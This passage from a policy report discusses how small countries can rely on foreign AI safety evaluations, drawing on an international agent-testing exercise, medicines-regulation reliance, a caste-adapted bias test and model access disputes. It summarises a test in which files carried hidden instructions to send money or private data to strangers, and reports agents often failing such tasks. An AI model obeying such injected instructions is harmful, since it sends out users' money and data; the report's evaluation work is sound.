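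Members have run several tests together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third joint exercise, in 2025, moved from chatbots to AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

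To test for fraud and data leaks, the researchers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, an ordinary request contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post. The agents' tools were simulated, so mistakes caused no real harm. Human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other AI models also judged the attempts.

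The better agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best results reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots. The pass rate also reflects both safety and competence, since agents often failed harmless tasks because they could not use their tools.

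The test did not show that agents are generally less safe in languages other than English. Across both agents, the pass rate was about 40% in English and 35% in Kiswahili. With 312 attempts in each language, that gap could easily be due to chance, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

There is better evidence that automated judging is unreliable. On the Kiswahili tasks, the judge models disagreed with the human annotators about 40% of the time, while the lowest rate for any language was 15%. Even in English, a judge model passed one agent on 18 of 25 ordinary requests with a trap, while Japan's annotators passed it on only 7. A ministry that saw only the automated score would have thought the agent was fairly safe. The human marks are imperfect too, because annotators disagreed about cases such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

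In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on security puzzles. Ten attempts at each puzzle reduced uncertainty little more than five did. Giving the models a larger computing budget also stopped helping fairly early. Both findings could save a small team money, but only if they hold for newer models. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate cyber risks, which is a reason to check.

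### What Kenya gets from membership

Kenya seems to have taken part with only about four people, judging by the exercise's list of 70 contributors, which appears to be grouped by country. The Kenyan team wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, which the other participants also used. Singapore ran the tests on its own software and sent the results to each country with instructions for marking them. Kenya analysed the Kiswahili results and helped to analyse the hacking tests.

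This is a sensible division of labour. Singapore supplied the software and Kenya supplied the language, which Singapore could not easily have found at home. Kenya's staff also got practice, which in Cohen and Levinthal's model makes later outside findings easier to use. They did it without a large institute. The exercise refers to a "Kenya AISI", but Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa in 2025. (The network also admits government offices with a mandate for the work.)

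When a user openly asked for something harmful in Kiswahili, the two agents refused outright only 23% of the time. The weaker agent failed on all 29 harmful requests that involved sensitive information. It also did not answer in Kiswahili in about a quarter of its attempts, often switching to English partway through.

A Kenyan ministry would still struggle to act on this. The published results list the agents only as Model A and Model B, so an official choosing a product cannot tell which one failed. The members may know the names, but the ministry would have to ask them. Seah and colleagues also advise against reading too much into the scores. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and it gave Kenya experience and a reusable set of tasks.

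### Guidance for testers

In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agree, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also explain their main findings in terms non-specialists can understand, which would help readers with little expertise more than any of the other points.

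In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with longer guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluations, in which software marks a model's answers. It explains how to choose an existing test, get the model's best performance, run the test and find errors. It also tells testers to compare automated marks with human marks on a representative sample, which the joint exercise had shown to be necessary.

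The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, build a new test, or test safeguards by attacking them. This is reasonable for a first document for professional testers, but a small government mostly needs to interpret other people's results, and it may need a new test for a danger nobody else has studied.

France's evaluation institute offers such a government more useful advice. It recommends first establishing who will make the decision and which results would change it, then running a small test and going deeper only if a warning sign appears. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice along with a Canadian paper on what to share. The Canadian institute favours openness but would withhold sensitive material, such as the questions in a test on biological weapons. This is prudent, but a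 country relying on such a test cannot check all of it.

Members also have their own aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement.

### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Medicines regulators have practised reliance for much longer, because a small country cannot repeat the clinical trials for every drug. In the World Health Organization's definition, a regulator that relies on a foreign assessment remains independent and accountable for its own decision. (If it simply accepts the foreign decision as its own, the term is recognition.)

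The WHO helps regulators judge whom to trust by grading national systems at four maturity levels. A country at level 1 has only some elements of a regulatory system, and one at level 2 performs the essential functions in part. A level 3 system is stable and works well, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving. The grade covers inspections, laboratories and monitoring of side effects as well as approvals. Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, in 2018. Regulators at every level, including level 4, can rely on others.

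Under one WHO procedure, the WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports with national regulators if the company agrees. Each regulator checks that the company is offering it the same product, considers local conditions, and aims to decide within 90 days. Countries can also do assessments jointly. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began doing this for some applications in 2013, and other southern African countries later joined. Each country still issues its own approvals.

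Reliance can save time, since an ordinary review in a poorer country can take more than a year. Some regulators have met the 90-day target and others have missed it, so having the foreign report is not enough to guarantee a fast decision. The comparison also somewhat overstates the time saved, because products in the WHO procedure would probably have moved faster than average anyway. They have already passed one assessment and come from companies willing to share their files.

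It is harder to show that reliance improves decisions. A small regulator with three assessors will surely miss things that a large one would find, which is a good reason to use the large one's report. But proving that decisions improve would require comparing similar products and counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, since the speed of an approval does not show whether it was right.

### Why an AI model is harder to rely on

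A foreign evaluation of an AI model may be out of date by the time it is published, because the developer may change the model every few weeks without telling any government. If a foreign institute needs two months to test a model and publish the result, and the developer updates the model every month, the result is about two versions behind when it appears. A medicines regulator can rely on a foreign assessment because the tablet in the local pharmacy has the same ingredients as the one in the trial, and the manufacturer normally has to tell the regulator if it changes the formula or moves to another factory.

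The same version of a model can also behave differently in two places. A hospital may add its own instructions, connect the model to patient records, or switch off a filter that blocked too many questions, and its nurses may write in a mixture of two languages. Patients in different countries also respond differently to some drugs, but unlike a drug, a model can gain new abilities when a hospital connects it to a database. The network's members agree that they should test whole systems as well as models, but in February they listed how to do so as an open question.

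Medicines regulation also has institutions that AI testing lacks. No organization grades AI safety institutes the way the WHO grades medicines regulators, so a ministry has to judge for itself whether a foreign institute is competent and independent. AI developers usually don't let an international body share their full test files with every interested government.

A ministry can reduce the problem of changing versions by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to say which version it supplies and to give notice before each update. The ministry can then repeat a short test of its own. This works for software that the ministry buys, but does little about a public chatbot that millions of citizens already use.

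### Adding caste to a bias test

India shows that a country may still have much local work to do even when a good test exists. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical item describes two people and asks which one did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that nobody can know, but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The original test covers characteristics including age, gender, race, religion and disability, but not caste. A model could therefore do well on it and still assume that a person from a lower caste is more likely to have stolen something.

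Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how evaluators in India adapted the test. They did five things before they could run it:

1. They checked the existing questions by hand and removed, changed or added some.
2. Human annotators confirmed that the questions made sense in India.
3. They translated the questions into seven Indian languages.
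4. Human translators checked the automated translations.
5. They developed new measures for scoring the answers.

Most of this work depends more on people who know the society than on computing power. Suppose the test has 300 questions and is translated into seven languages. Checking the 2,100 translations at five minutes each would take 175 hours, or about 22 working days. A ministry can spare that time, but it has to find fluent speakers of all seven languages who will recognise insults that a foreigner would miss. Seven languages would also cover only about a third of India's 22 official languages.

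Running the test costs money too. Many of the 20 practitioners Dias interviewed in Asia, Latin America and Africa saw the shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. Access to a closed model can cost thousands of dollars. A foreign partner could easily pay for both, as Singapore in effect did when it ran Kenya's tests.

Other countries can then borrow the adapted test. A ministry in Nepal, where caste discrimination also exists, would do better to start from the Indian questions than from the American ones. The choice of which risks to evaluate should also reflect local concerns. Dias reports that AI-enabled scams are a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry more about the environment and control over indigenous data.

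### Models that only two governments see

A country can rely on a foreign test only if the tester gets access to the model and shares the result. Britain's AISI was the only tester outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, so the network's other eight members had to depend on what Britain or the United States told them.

Even large economies can lose access quickly. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of American export controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that when Britain's access came into question in September, a senior American official defended the White House's request by saying "they're American companies".

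The White House reversed the decision in October. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A country that relies on AISI therefore also depends indirectly on White House decisions.

Testers with access to a model may still be unable to share what they find. CAISI, for example, kept testing after it had to stop publishing its assessments, so a health ministry in another country cannot read them, however good they may be. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that analysts expected less sharing with the public and other researchers if security agencies took more control.

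Most small countries lose less from this than Britain would. They could not delay a release anyway, and once a model is on sale they can test it or read what others have found. The exception is a model that the public cannot buy but that can find weaknesses in software everywhere. Governments that never see such a model still need a warning so they can repair their systems, and they depend on somebody choosing to send one.

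### Regional and global bodies

Regional bodies could share the work among countries that have similar languages and problems. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union. They also mention calls for a regional taskforce under the African AI Council. Sharing could greatly reduce the work each country has to do. For example, Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so if a good Kiswahili test takes 300 days of work to build, the three countries could contribute 100 days each.

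Two African centres have opened since then, at the University of Cape Town and in Eswatini, but neither is the continental institute that Segun and colleagues had in mind. Such an institute would probably have no power to give orders. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) points out that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy is non-binding guidance. Each member state would still need an official who could read the institute's reports and act on them.

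In 2025, Southeast Asian governments agreed to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had promoted, rather than a single institute. Singapore belongs to ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental organisation, and could run tests for its neighbours much as it did for Kenya. But the agreement alone doesn't give Laos or Cambodia access to a tester.

Global bodies mostly offer knowledge and training. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before a UN dialogue in Geneva. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues for linking the panel to the testing network so that more countries have a say in what testers measure. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI and helped lead the dialogue's safety session. The panel can tell a minister what is known about medical chatbots in general,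 but it does not test the one used in the minister's hospitals.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, likely to be based in Shanghai, and presented it partly as a way to help developing countries build capacity. A small government should ask any such body whether it would test a specific product in a specific language, and whether it would send people during an emergency. Courses and conferences are useful, but they provide neither product testing nor emergency staff.

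International help with incidents is less developed than help with tests. The World Internet Conference lists cross-border exchange of risk information among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it covers. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually be open to the public (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). A registry would help a country learn from incidents elsewhere, but during an incident at home the country would also need to hear directly from the developer.

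In the same month, the American government's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If those reports go only to American agencies, other countries will depend on the American government to share them.

### Three officials and a hundred questions

Relying on work done elsewhere takes much less capacity than testing frontier models. The three officials in the earlier example had set aside 200 working days a year for an audit. In those days they could instead read 40 foreign reports at two days each and run ten local checks at 12 days each.

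A local check can be simple. Suppose a foreign institute asked a chatbot 1,000 medical questions in English and found that 4% of the answers were harmful. A health ministry wants to use the chatbot in Kiswahili. It chooses 100 of the questions at random, has them translated, and asks two nurses to each mark all the chatbot's answers as harmful or not. At five minutes an answer, each nurse needs a little over eight hours.

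| Harmful answers out of 100 | 95% interval | What the ministry can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 4% | The chatbot is probably no worse in Kiswahili |
| 5 | 2% to 11% | The foreign result may hold, but the true rate could be nearly three times as high |
| 15 | 9% to 23% | The chatbot is clearly worse, and the ministry should not rely on the foreign result |

A hundred questions can expose a serious failure in the local language but cannot rule out a rare one. If the chatbot gave fatal advice once in 1,000 answers, the nurses would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. To detect failures this rare, the ministry has to rely on the larger foreign test and on reports from clinics once the chatbot is in use.

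The officials need more than funding. At least one of them must understand an evaluation well enough to notice if it covered a different version or use of a system from the government's own. They must also know which systems the government runs and be able to quickly reach someone who can refuse a purchase or switch a system off. Foreign specialists can help investigate an incident by video call within a day, but they cannot order a system switched off. If three officials shared on-call duty, each would cover about 17 weeks a year, which is tiring but possible.

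A government below this level can be too cautious or not cautious enough. It may treat a foreign test as a certificate and buy a system that fails in the country's language. It may leave a warning unread, as Services Australia did for a day and a half despite having far more staff. If nobody can tell a serious warning from a trivial one, a minister might ban a useful product because of a flaw the developer fixed months ago.

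A case from medicines regulation shows what can happen when a country cannot check what it imports. In October 2022 the WHO warned that four cough and cold syrups found in the Gambia contained toxic chemicals and might be linked to the deaths of 66 children. The syrups came from a manufacturer in India, and the Gambia had no laboratory that could test them. Indian authorities later said the samples they tested in India were safe. Whatever the explanation, testing in India could not protect children from what was in the bottles that reached the Gambia.

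A government that cannot spare three people could share a team of three with a neighbour that uses the same language and similar systems, as long as each country keeps an official who can act on what the team finds. Until then, it would be safer to keep AI out of decisions where nobody would notice a mistake, although this would also exclude some systems that would have helped people.
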